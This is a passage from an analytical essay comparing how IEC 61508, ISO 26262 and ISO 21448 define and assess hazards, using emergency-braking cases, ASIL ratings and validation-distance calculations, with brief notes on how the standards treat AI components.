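If testing cannot confirm the number, the claim needs other support. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from parts wearing out at rates engineers can measure, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, design or code. A systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, even if the part is replaced with an identical new one.

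According to IEC's 2025 draft, engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, so the standard prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling them. A manufacturer that meets all the requirements may claim the target failure measure for its safety function. The figure of 0.0005 for the reactor's software is therefore a judgement about how carefully people worked. Ladkin objects that nobody has shown that a particular development technique produces a particular failure rate.

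The omission of cyclists from the specification in case B is a systematic fault of this kind. The brake does not respond to any cyclist, on any car of that model, until someone corrects the specification.

Such mistakes appear to be common. In *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification accounted for 44% of them, and changes made after the system entered service for 21%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

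The 44% represents only 15 incidents, and they were not a random sample of control-system accidents, so the exact shares mean little. But the result fits the Mars Polar Lander and the Warsaw landing, and it supports Fowler's complaint. Calculating how often components fail reveals almost nothing about the largest group of causes in the list.

The standard offers some protection against a bad specification because it requires engineers to derive the safety requirements from the hazard analysis. A reviewer who compares the two can notice that the specification omits cyclists, but only if the hazard analysis includes them.

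### When the software is the source of danger

The model works best when the danger and the protection are separate. A Boeing 767 has a mechanical lock that stops the engines from reversing their thrust in flight, and Ladkin considers this a proper safety function. Separate protection can still fail. A 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991 after an engine reversed its thrust in flight, and later tests showed that debris from worn seals could jam the lock.

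On the Airbus A320, the type that overran the runway at Warsaw, software does the same job through logical conditions that also serve other purposes. Ladkin thinks it is inappropriate to call any part of that logic a safety function. The designers met a safety requirement by getting the control software right, and they had no separate protective device to assign a SIL to.

Some software controls no machine. For example, a routing program might send a lorry driver towards a bridge that is too low for the lorry. On Fowler's broad reading of the EUC, the lorries are the EUC, and the program and the drivers together form the control system. The hazard analysis then has to cover the program's ordinary advice as well as software crashes. A sensor that detects tall vehicles and turns on a warning light before the bridge would be a safety function in the usual sense.

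An app that identifies wild mushrooms is a harder case. If it calls a poisonous mushroom edible, the user may die, but the only equipment involved is a phone that is working correctly. The definition of the EUC includes equipment used for "other activities", but the EUC must still be equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant. The phone could count as the apparatus, but the standard excludes hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock. That example suggests that the committee had physical dangers in mind and not false information, so the exclusion may not apply. Even if it doesn't, an engineer would have to invent most of the analysis, including what a "safe state" is for somebody who already believes the app. General-purpose AI models, whose output is mostly text, raise the same difficulty.

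IEC 61508's general definition of a hazard easily covers the app, since bad advice is a potential source of harm. The procedure built around that definition is harder to apply, because it assumes there is equipment to make safe.

### The third edition and artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition remains in force while the third goes through its last stages. IEC had the final text of Part 2, on hardware and systems, ready for formal approval in May 2026. Voting on Part 3, on software, closed on the same day as voting on Part 1, according to IEC's register. IEC's list of significant changes to Part 1 includes a clarification of how the standard applies to AI. The list in the 2025 draft of Part 4, on definitions, includes new terms for classes of AI but no new definition of hazard.

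The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. They depend on whether engineers can show that a technology is safe enough:

- **Class I** is AI that they can develop and review with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II** is AI for which those standards are not enough, but for which they can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties.
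- **Class III** is AI for which no such set of methods is known.

The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe how much the AI influences the final system. The same program is a smaller concern if it only helps engineers during development than if it decides when to brake.

The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I software without further conditions, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope does not include class III software, though a note allows engineers to use SILs for the hardware that runs it. A manufacturer could therefore use a SIL 3 computer to run a program that has no SIL under the standard.

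Machine learning also complicates the idea of a specification mistake. A program that learns from examples may have no complete specification written in advance, which TR 5469 lists among the obstacles to checking such programs. It also warns that a learned model will be wrong if the training data omit important cases. An emergency brake trained on pictures without cyclists would repeat case B, but a reviewer would have to search a million photographs for the omission instead of a requirements document.

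TS 22440 is meant to supply firmer rules. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for its adoption of Part 1, lists three cases: AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system containing AI. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a guide for developers who put AI into safety functions.

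IEC 61508 best suits an AI system surrounded by conventional protection, because the AI is then part of the equipment under control. Suppose a learned program steers a factory robot, and a light curtain cuts the power when somebody reaches into the robot's workspace. Only the light curtain needs a SIL, and nobody has to predict what the program will do. The engineers must also check that the light curtain cuts the power early enough for the fastest movement the arm can make, even when the program is working as its designers intended.

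## Why does ISO 26262 count only malfunctioning behaviour?

IEC 61508 starts with a dangerous machine and adds electronics to protect people from it, whereas ISO 26262 starts with the electronics. Engineers choose a vehicle system, such as the steering or an emergency brake, and ask how it could injure somebody by malfunctioning. The standard does not cover injuries that the system might cause while working as its makers intended.

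The restriction comes from two definitions in ISO 26262. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item", where the item is the vehicle system under analysis. Malfunctioning behaviour is defined as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" (quoted in Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*).

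The committee knew that its definition of a hazard was narrower than the usual one. The Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces a note to the second edition's entry: "This definition is restricted to the scope of the ISO 26262 series of standards". The note also gives "potential source of harm" as a more general definition. The committee therefore left harm done by a working system outside the scope of ISO 26262, without claiming that such a system is harmless.

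ISO 26262 could have kept the general meaning of "hazard" and still covered only malfunctions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the standard's definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk "due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behavior" of electronic systems, which already limits the subject to malfunctions. Because the standard also narrows the word "hazard", engineers who use its vocabulary have no ready term for the danger to the driver behind in case D, where the brake correctly stops the car for a child.

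### Nominal performance

The scope clause makes the same exclusion. In the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), it states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well working electrical and electronic systems do their job. This applies "even if dedicated functional performance standards exist for these systems", such as active and passive safety systems, brake systems and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead.

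In the second edition, the committee deleted the whole sentence from Part 1, the vocabulary, as a marked-up comparison of the two editions in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) shows. In Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, ISO kept the exclusion but dropped the "even if" and the examples. The foreword's list of main changes doesn't mention either edit. Engineers look for hazards in Part 3, so the deletion from Part 1 probably changes little in practice.

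Both editions also exclude fire, electric shock, toxicity and similar dangers unless malfunctioning electronics directly cause them. A battery fire is therefore in scope if a faulty charging controller overheats the battery, but not if a crash punctures it.

### From a function to a safety goal

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) applies these definitions. It begins with an item definition, which describes what the system does, where its limits are and how it interacts with its surroundings, but not how engineers will build it. Schildbach notes that an item must have at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. In the emergency brake, these might be a camera, a computer and the brakes. The item's function is to brake hard when a collision is close.

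Analysts then work out how each function could go wrong. One technique is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s. A team applies a list of guide words to each function. Bagschik and colleagues used words such as "absent", "wrong", "too large" and "too small" for a vehicle's actions. For the emergency brake, these words lead to at least four malfunctions: it doesn't brake, or it brakes at the wrong time, too hard or too gently.

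Whether a malfunction can hurt anyone depends on the driving situation, so the next step is to combine malfunctions with driving situations to form hazardous events. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a winding road at night. The analysts assume that every other sufficiently independent system is working. They also have to ignore any safety mechanisms they plan to add, because the analysis is meant to determine how much protection the item needs.

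They rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the driving situation arises, not how often the system malfunctions.
- **Controllability** runs from C0, which people can generally control, to C3, which they can hardly control or cannot control at all.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Schildbach gives a simple rule for finding it from their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough, and so does a zero in any rating, whatever the sum.

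Suppose the emergency brake stops the car on a clear motorway, as in case A. A rear-end collision at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving with another car close behind is very common, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends mostly on the driver behind, because the standard's definition includes people outside the vehicle. At 108 km/h (30 metres a second), a driver following 30 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and so hits the car in front even if both cars brake equally well. Controllability is therefore C3, and 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 gives ASIL D.

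Other situations and assumptions change the result. The ratings below are illustrations, and another team could defend different ones.

| The car brakes hard for no reason | S | E | C | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same, if most following drivers could avoid a collision | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Motorway in heavy snow, lorry close behind | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |
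| Slow city street, car close behind | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Empty road, belted driver unhurt | 0 | 4 | 0 | – | QM |

The snow example shows a weakness in the method. Braking for no reason in front of a lorry is at least as dangerous on snow as on a dry motorway, but the snow case gets a lower rating because it is rarer. Bagschik and colleagues warn that very detailed scenes distort the assessment in this way. An analyst who split motorway driving into enough narrow situations could rate each one ASIL B and never reach ASIL D.

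Finally, the analysts write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard unless a collision is close". The goal and the technical requirements that engineers derive from it carry the rating of the hazardous event. Schildbach lists the target rate for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 per billion hours for ASIL B and C.

A safety goal for one malfunction can make a different accident more likely. Suppose the engineers require both a camera and a radar to detect an obstacle before the car brakes hard. A short circuit in one sensor then can't make the car brake hard on a clear road. But in case C, where low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, the car won't brake hard even if the radar detects him.

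### The hazardous event that nobody rates

In case D, the analysts have no malfunction to enter. The brake responds to the child at the right time and with the right force, so its response isn't absent, wrong, too large or too small. Without a malfunction there is no hazardous event, and therefore no ASIL or safety goal. Yet the driver behind faces the same sudden stop as in the first line of the table and has no more time to react.

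Justified stops may also be far more common than the false stops that the analysis covers. In the earlier calculation, the system braked hard once in 10,000 hours. If all those stops were justified, there would be 10,000 of them for every false stop that the ASIL D hardware target allows. This comparison leaves out false stops caused by software mistakes, and only justified stops save people. Even so, a HARA could be complete by the standard's rules and still omit most of the hard stops that following drivers will face.

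There is a reasonable defence of counting only malfunctioning behaviour. An ASIL determines how carefully engineers must guard against faults, and that care would not help the driver behind in case D, because a computer that never fails would brake just as hard for the child. Earlier and gentler braking might help, but that means changing the function rather than making it more dependable, and ASILs are not designed for choosing between functions. This explains why case D doesn't belong in a table of ASILs, but it doesn't show that somebody else will analyse it.

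### Reasons given and reasons inferred

The introduction to the first edition gives the drafters' reasons for writing the standard. They wanted to adapt IEC 61508 to vehicle electronics and set requirements for relations with suppliers. They also saw growing risks from "systematic failures and random hardware failures" as cars acquired more software and more complex combinations of mechanics and electronics.

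These are good reasons for a standard about malfunctions, but they do not explain why harm from correct behaviour should not count as a hazard. The note to the definition refers only to the standard's scope. Any further explanation is an inference, in some cases made by engineers writing years later.

The most convincing explanation is that a human was driving. Schildbach writes that ISO 26262 was meant for conventional vehicles, with systems such as airbags, stability control and emergency brake assistance. If one of these failed, it could usually switch itself off and leave the driver to carry on. The assumption of a human driver also affects the controllability rating. When an emergency brake fails to respond, an analyst can argue for a lower rating because the driver can still brake, as in a car without the system. Schildbach expects the rating to rise to C3 in general for automated vehicles,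 because the person inside may be unable to take control.

Schildbach considers the safety of the intended function trivial or of minor relevance for traditional systems. That seems to understate the risk, since an airbag can injure a small passenger by inflating exactly as its designers intended. But the view was easier to believe when the driver made nearly all decisions about where and how fast to go.

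A related explanation is that the standard was written for familiar systems. Ward (2024), who heads functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes it in *Developments in ISO 26262* as "originally conceived against backdrop of 'commodity' systems", such as braking and steering. Everybody agreed that ordinary brakes should slow the car when the driver pressed the pedal, so the main worry was that they might not. An automatic emergency brake has to determine when to stop the car, and engineers can get that logic wrong without any part breaking.

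The first edition's reference to performance standards suggests a division of labour, in which other rules covered how well brakes or cruise control worked. The words "even if" weaken this explanation because, taken literally, they put performance out of scope whether or not another standard covers it. The clause also doesn't require anyone to check that such a standard exists for a new function.

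Suppliers may also have preferred a definition based on malfunctions. A carmaker buys the camera from one company and the brake controller from another. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker and its suppliers sign a development interface agreement, which specifies who does which work and who provides which evidence. The controller's supplier can promise that its product will rarely send a false braking command, but no supplier can promise that other drivers will keep their distance. Engineers can also often trace a false command to one company's part. The drafters list supplier relations among their aims but do not connect them with the definition of a hazard, so this is a guess about their motives.

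Product liability law may be another reason ISO 26262 counts only malfunctioning behaviour. According to Schildbach, some European countries, including Germany, excused a manufacturer that could prove the technology of the time had made it impossible to avoid or recognise a defect. ISO 26262 was thought to describe that state of technology more or less completely. A list of malfunctions and countermeasures is easier to show to a court than a judgement about whether a car should have braked so abruptly for a child.

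### What "design intent" lets in

The words "with respect to its design intent" could make the definition wider than it first appears. In case B, the engineers wanted the brake to protect cyclists but forgot to include them in the specification. When the car drives on towards a cyclist, it does something its makers did not intend, which is malfunctioning behaviour if the definition is read literally. On that reading, the danger to the cyclist is a hazard.

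The first edition supported this reading with a note to its definition of failure, "Incorrect specification is a source of failure". The second edition deletes the note and describes failure as the "termination of an intended behaviour" when a fault manifests. Case B is harder to fit into this wording, because the brake never responded to cyclists and so had no such behaviour to terminate.

However, the definition of malfunctioning behaviour still covers unintended behaviour as well as failure, and unintended behaviour need not involve a fault. The second edition's introduction also includes systematic failures in functional safety and lists requirements specification among the activities that affect it. The deletion therefore weakens the argument for including case B but does not refute it. The foreword gives no reason for the deletion. Perhaps the committee wanted to leave wrong specifications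 to ISO 21448, which was then in preparation.

Published interpretations differ on whether case B belongs in ISO 26262. Schildbach attributes most software errors to wrong requirements or coding mistakes, and discusses both as problems for the ISO 26262 development process. Ward gives the root causes of malfunctions as random hardware faults and systematic defects, and a forgotten requirement is a systematic defect as IEC 61508 uses the term. On these accounts, case B belongs in ISO 26262.

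But Schildbach also writes that functional safety is not concerned with the safety of intended behaviour, and Ward's diagram of unsafe behaviour assigns intended behaviour to ISO 21448. Case B therefore belongs to ISO 21448 if "intended" means what the engineers wrote down, but to ISO 26262 if it means what they wanted. Neither author says which is meant. The second reading seems better because the definition refers to intent, not to the specification.

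Case C is a harder test of that reading. The makers wanted the car to brake for pedestrians in daylight, so its failure to brake when the sun is low is also unintended. Under the definition alone, the danger to the pedestrian would be a hazard too. The scope clause excludes it because the camera's limits are a matter of nominal performance. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) says that hazards due to performance limits and foreseeable misuse "remain unidentified" if engineers search only for functional safety hazards.

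Bagschik and colleagues worked on an unmanned vehicle that follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway and protects road workers from traffic. They recognised that accidents could happen without a malfunction if the vehicle operated outside its stated limits, for example in unsuitable weather. They included such situations in their search for hazards and counted each departure from the limits as a single failure. This let them keep the ISO 26262 procedure while looking for more than the standard's definition requires.

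For case B, how the team writes its item definition may matter more than any of these interpretations. If the definition describes the function as braking for cars and pedestrians, the analysts will ask what happens when the system fails to brake for a car or a pedestrian, and they may not think of cyclists. If their list of driving situations includes a cyclist ahead, they may notice the omission, even if they believe the standard does not require them to look for it.

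None of these readings lets in case D, because the makers intended the car to stop for the child.

### How HARA finds hazards

Some engineers object more to the standard's guidance on finding hazards than to its definition of them. In a review quoted by Bagschik and colleagues, Van Eikema Hommes argues that "the lack of guidance on hazard identification and elimination" prevents the standard from adequately assuring safety. ISO 26262 does require a systematic search for hazards, and it suggests techniques such as brainstorming, checklists, records of past quality problems, field studies, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces the effects of failures in parts or functions.

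Bagschik and colleagues found most of these techniques unsuitable for their protective vehicle. Unstructured brainstorming and checklists could not cover the variety of driving situations. There were no quality records or field studies, because no such vehicle had existed before. Classical FMEA needs a detailed design, which does not yet exist when HARA is done.

They instead drew a graph of the vehicle's skills, from following the vehicle ahead down to detecting the edge of the lane, and applied guide words to each skill. A database then combined the malfunctions with scenes made up of road markings, weather, traffic, speed and obstacles, and removed nonsensical combinations, such as failing to notice an object when none was present. Graubohm and colleagues report that the method still produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios, even though the vehicle had a very limited job.

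Many of these were duplicates in practice. Graubohm and colleagues describe an automated car that drifts into the opposite lane towards an oncoming vehicle. They list nine kinds of malfunction that could cause this, including poor lane detection, a bad map position and a defective wheel. An analyst who starts from malfunctions may have to examine the same drift nine times.

Their alternative is to start from what the car visibly does. If M is the set of malfunctions and S the set of scenes, the ordinary method produces |M × S| scenarios. The new one uses D, the set of deviations from desired behaviour:

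|D × S| < |M × S|

The second method produces fewer scenarios whenever there are fewer deviations than malfunctions, as Graubohm and colleagues found for complex automated driving systems. With 100 scenes and only the nine malfunctions that cause the drift, the first method would produce 900 scenarios and the second 100. For a whole vehicle, they use six main deviations: the car fails to accelerate, brake or change direction when it should, or does one of these improperly.

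The change also lets analysts find cases B and C along with case A, without first deciding what counts as a malfunction. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian deviates in the same way whether a wire has broken, the sun is shining into the camera or the engineers forgot to include pedestrians in the specification.

Graubohm and colleagues' method no longer depends on malfunctions, but it still misses case D because it assumes that each scenario includes a desired behaviour "which does not lead to any hazards". There may be no such behaviour when a child is close in front and another car is close behind. If the analysts record hard braking as the desired response, they will examine what happens when the car brakes too late or not at all, but not what happens when it brakes hard as desired.

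### The third edition

The next edition seems unlikely to change this. In January 2024, Ward expected it to be published in the last quarter of 2027, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) also gave 2027. The October ballot on Part 8 (supporting processes) lasts 12 weeks, according to ISO's register entry, so it ends in early January 2027. Ballots on Part 5 (hardware) and Part 10 (guidelines) began the same day.

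A new definition of hazard would belong in Part 1. Comments on its second working draft closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's entry for that draft. The scope statement in the entry keeps its 2018 wording, including "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour". This is weak evidence about the definition, because a committee can carry an old scope statement through several drafts before revising it. But neither this entry nor the one for Part 8 shows any move towards the general definition.

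Part 3 is being renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles* entry for the project. Ward's questions for the new edition suggest why the item is getting attention. Carmakers are moving functions that used to have their own electronics onto a few central computers, which makes it harder to say where the braking system ends and another system begins. Ward also asks how engineers should handle conflicts between ISO 26262 and related standards, including ISO 21448, but takes the division between malfunction and intended behaviour as given.

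## What did ISO 21448 add to malfunctions?

ISO 21448 added hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a vehicle function was specified incompletely or its technology isn't good enough. ISO 26262, by contrast, assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. According to the introduction of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a function may be dangerous because, for example, it perceives its surroundings wrongly, copes badly with changes in weather or sensor input, or makes decisions that people do not expect.

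Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, according to Putze and colleagues. ISO first issued it in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, which a committee can publish before a full standard is ready. The full standard followed in June 2022. It covers every level of driving automation, up to cars that never need a driver, and adds a clause on monitoring cars once customers are using them. The committee also reworked the definitions, "in particular to clarify the hazard model".

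ISO says that ISO 21448 is not intended for existing functions, such as airbags and stability control, that engineers already have well-trusted ways of checking. So neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 covers an injury to a small passenger from an airbag that inflates correctly.

### One changed word

ISO 21448 adapts the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262. It replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level", so it defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". It also omits the note about the more general definition.

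The other main definitions explain where hazardous behaviour comes from:

- The **intended functionality** is the "specified functionality" of the vehicle.
- An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. One example is a cruise control that follows too closely because its specification of the following distance is incomplete.
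- A **performance insufficiency** is a technical limit that contributes in the same way, such as a sensor's short range or a computer's lack of speed.
- A **functional insufficiency** is either of these.
- A **triggering condition** is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off the system's reaction.
- The **safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)** is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies.

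ISO illustrates a triggering condition with an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor object recognition. The triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a car. For the driver behind, the result is the same as in case A, where a short circuit stops the car on a clear road. But the cause is different, so a different standard covers how to prevent it.

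An insufficiency also counts if it leaves the car unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a driver might fall asleep while using a motorway assistant that requires constant supervision. ISO calls this indirect misuse because falling asleep does not cause a steering error but leaves nobody awake to correct one. Direct misuse can itself be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car drives past a stop sign.

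The committee defined "intended" as "specified", which avoided the ambiguity of "design intent" in ISO 26262. This makes the vocabulary easier to apply, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of "intended". Putze and colleagues point out that society's demands, the engineers' intention and the specification can all differ.

### The forgotten cyclists and the low sun

These definitions cover cases B and C, which fitted ISO 26262 badly. In case B, the omission of cyclists is an insufficiency of specification, a cyclist in the car's path is the triggering condition, and driving on towards her is the hazardous behaviour. Analysts do not have to find out whether the makers forgot cyclists or left them out deliberately, because the definition doesn't mention intent.

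In case C, the camera's inability to pick out a pedestrian against low sun is a performance insufficiency, and the glare is part of the triggering condition. The wording of the specification matters much less under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262. If the makers had excluded low sun from the specification, an analyst might call the problem an insufficiency of specification instead, but it would still be a functional insufficiency.

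ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which is how IEC 61508 would class the missing cyclists. It says it treats them separately because they need different measures. In case C, engineers could modify the system (perhaps by adding a radar), restrict the function, or have the system hand control back to the driver.

ISO 26262 still covers case A. Whether ISO 21448 covers case D depends on whether a brake that correctly stops for a child can count as "insufficient".

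### Ice on a lorry

Putze and colleagues trace the steps from insufficiency to harm using the example of an automated car following a lorry with sheets of ice on it. The car has two weaknesses, and each starts a separate chain of steps.

| Step | The car stays too close | The car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The sensors can observe the load ahead only in part (performance) | The makers specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre (specification) |
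| Triggering condition | Ice is lying on the lorry | Ice is falling from the lorry |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not adjust its distance | The car makes the evasive manoeuvre |
| Hazard | The distance to the lorry is too short | The car endangers a vehicle in the next lane, or its own occupants by swerving |
| Possible harm | The ice hits the car and injures its passengers | People are hurt in a collision, or because the car rolls over |

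The hazardous event comes between the hazard and the harm, when the hazard occurs in a scenario where it can hurt somebody. In the first chain, a short distance to the lorry does no damage while the ice stays in place, so the hazardous event begins when the ice starts to fall. A person or the car itself may still prevent the injury by braking in time.

The first chain also shows that doing nothing can be hazardous behaviour. The second begins with a manoeuvre that is often the right response to falling ice and becomes hazardous only if the car performs it dangerously or in the wrong place.

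Putze and colleagues deliberately put the hazard early in the chain, whereas some of the standard's examples treat a collision as the hazard. An analyst who starts from the collision can consider how seat belts and airbags might limit the injuries, while one who starts from the short distance can also consider emergency braking, which is useful until impact.

The standard describes the further steps inside the car less fully. An object detector might miss an obstacle in a single camera frame, and the car could make up for the delay by braking slightly harder. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car will hit it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, argue that the standard's model lacks the concepts to describe such sequences of errors. They propose specifying the dangerous pattern, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an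 approach.

### A circle of definitions

Nearly all of these terms depend on "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Putze and colleagues tried to work out its meaning from the diagrams in ISO 21448, which show it as behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that arises when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. Defining it this way would be circular, because the standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define a hazard, a triggering condition and both kinds of functional insufficiency. Since SOTIF depends on these definitions, Putze and colleagues conclude that the standard does not clearly define even its central aim.

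In many cases this causes no problems. Driving into a cyclist, for example, is obviously hazardous. But suppose a car brakes moderately for half a second because of a plastic bag. Engineers only have to look for the causes and estimate how often it will happen if they call this hazardous. An ISO note helps somewhat by allowing them to set physical parameters for when a specific behaviour counts as hazardous. A manufacturer might limit how hard and for how long the car may brake without reason, but the definitions don't specify what that limit should be.

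The repair that Putze and colleagues propose is to start from harm and define each term by means of the ones before it:

harm → hazard → hazardous behaviour → functional insufficiency and triggering condition

They return to Guide 51's general definition of "hazard" as a potential source of harm. Hazardous behaviour is then "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", and the remaining definitions can stay as they are. The committee had this general definition available when it deleted the note.

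The repair would leave the subject of the standard unchanged. The word "hazard" would regain its usual meaning, and the definition of SOTIF would still limit the standard to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. The new definition of hazardous behaviour is very wide, though, because almost anything a car does in traffic can lead to a hazard. Engineers would still have to judge which behaviours are likely and serious enough to need work.

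### Known and unknown scenarios

After identifying the hazards, analysts rate severity and controllability as in ISO 26262, but they only need to know whether each rating is above zero. They don't assign an ASIL, and they don't consider exposure at this stage. If either rating is zero, they document the evidence for it. Otherwise they must set an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and then look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to the hazard.

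Putze and colleagues consider this a step back from ISO 26262 and find no explanation for it. They also note that a controllability rating of zero means only that people can control the event "in general". A rare but real harm could therefore drop out of the analysis at this point.

An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, or a qualitative judgement, such as a requirement that the new system be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. The remaining risk must be lower than the criterion, and there must be no known scenario that could create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A car that its makers knew to be bad at detecting people in wheelchairs would therefore be unacceptable, even if its average risk were low enough.

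The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Case C is in area 3 until a test driver discovers that low sun blinds the camera, which moves it to area 2. It moves to area 1 if the engineers then fit a radar and show that the car brakes properly. Area 4 might include a man carrying a door across the road, if nobody has thought of that scenario but the car would stop for him anyway.

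Engineers deal with the two hazardous areas differently, and ISO gave each its own clause in the 2021 draft. They can test a scenario in area 2 directly, for example by driving towards a dummy at sunset. They do not know the scenarios in area 3, so they have to search for them by driving long distances or running varied simulations, and then use what they have found to argue that little remains undiscovered.

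### How many kilometres are enough?

This argument needs a stopping point, which the standard calls a validation target. It is a value that engineers use to argue that the car meets the acceptance criterion, such as a certain distance without any hazardous behaviour. An annex shows how to derive one, and in the ISO draft of 2021 the example is an emergency brake that activates when it should not. Putze and colleagues reproduce the formula:

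A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

Here A is the acceptable rate of a given harm, and R is the rate of hazardous behaviour that could produce it. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a scenario where it can do harm, P(C) is the probability that nobody then controls the situation, and P(S) is the probability that the result is as severe as the given harm.

Suppose people will accept one injury from false braking in 100 million kilometres. As in the earlier calculation, another car is following too closely one time in five, and half of those drivers fail to stop. Suppose also that one such collision in ten injures somebody. Then

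R = 0.00000001 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.000001

so the car may brake falsely once in a million kilometres. The next step assumes that false stops occur independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of driving a distance d without one is then e^(−Rd). For a confidence level of 95%, engineers choose the distance at which a car that only just reaches the tolerable rate would have a 5% chance of showing no false stop:

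d = −ln(1 − 0.95) / R ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3 million kilometres

At 95% confidence, the distance driven without an event must therefore be about three times the shortest average distance between events that engineers will accept.

Thirty test cars that each covered 500 kilometres a day would need 200 days to drive 3 million kilometres. If the engineers set the target for injuries instead, the same cars would have to drive 300 million kilometres without causing an injury, which would take almost 55 years. It helps to set the target for false stops because they are a hundred times as common as the injuries they cause.

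Even a car with half the tolerable rate of false stops has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million kilometres without one. If one false stop occurs, the total distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 4.7 million kilometres. If the engineers respond by changing the software, the distance already driven is evidence only about the old version. Driving conditions also matter, because any amount of driving in summer reveals little about how the car responds to low winter sun.

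Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in the annex's formula. First, each probability should depend on all the earlier steps. For example, the chance that the driver behind can stop depends on how hard the car brakes, as well as on whether another car is close. Second, the formula covers a single hazardous behaviour, but several may cause the same harm. If false stops and excessively hard stops each use up the whole allowance of one injury in 100 million kilometres, the total is twice what people accepted. Third, the annex takes the probabilities from existing field data, although they depend on the car. An automated car that uses motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries and meet more falling ice.

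Their alternative adds up every identified combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

This corrects the arithmetic, but engineers then have to justify every probability for the particular car, and the paper leaves how to obtain those probabilities to future research. The inequality also assumes that the harm happens only in ways the engineers have identified. Area 3 exists because that assumption may be false, so the sum cannot replace exploratory testing.

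A manufacturer can comply with ISO 21448 without calculating any of this. Putze and colleagues note that the standard's binding requirements are few and abstract, and that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all allow purely qualitative evaluation.

There was also little published experience to learn from in 2024, according to Conrad and Schildbach (2024) in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*. They applied the standard to software that plans a car's path on German motorways, assuming that the map was always accurate, that the software received a complete list of nearby objects, and that the brakes and steering worked. They then looked for situations where the planner could still behave hazardously, and revised its design. Their analysis is one of the more detailed demonstrations of the method, although in a real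 car the map and the list of objects would have insufficiencies of their own.

### Machine-learned components

In December 2024 the same committee extended both car standards to AI with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its introduction keeps the existing division, with engineers adapting ISO 26262 to handle an AI system's malfunctioning behaviour and extending ISO 21448 to handle its functional insufficiencies.

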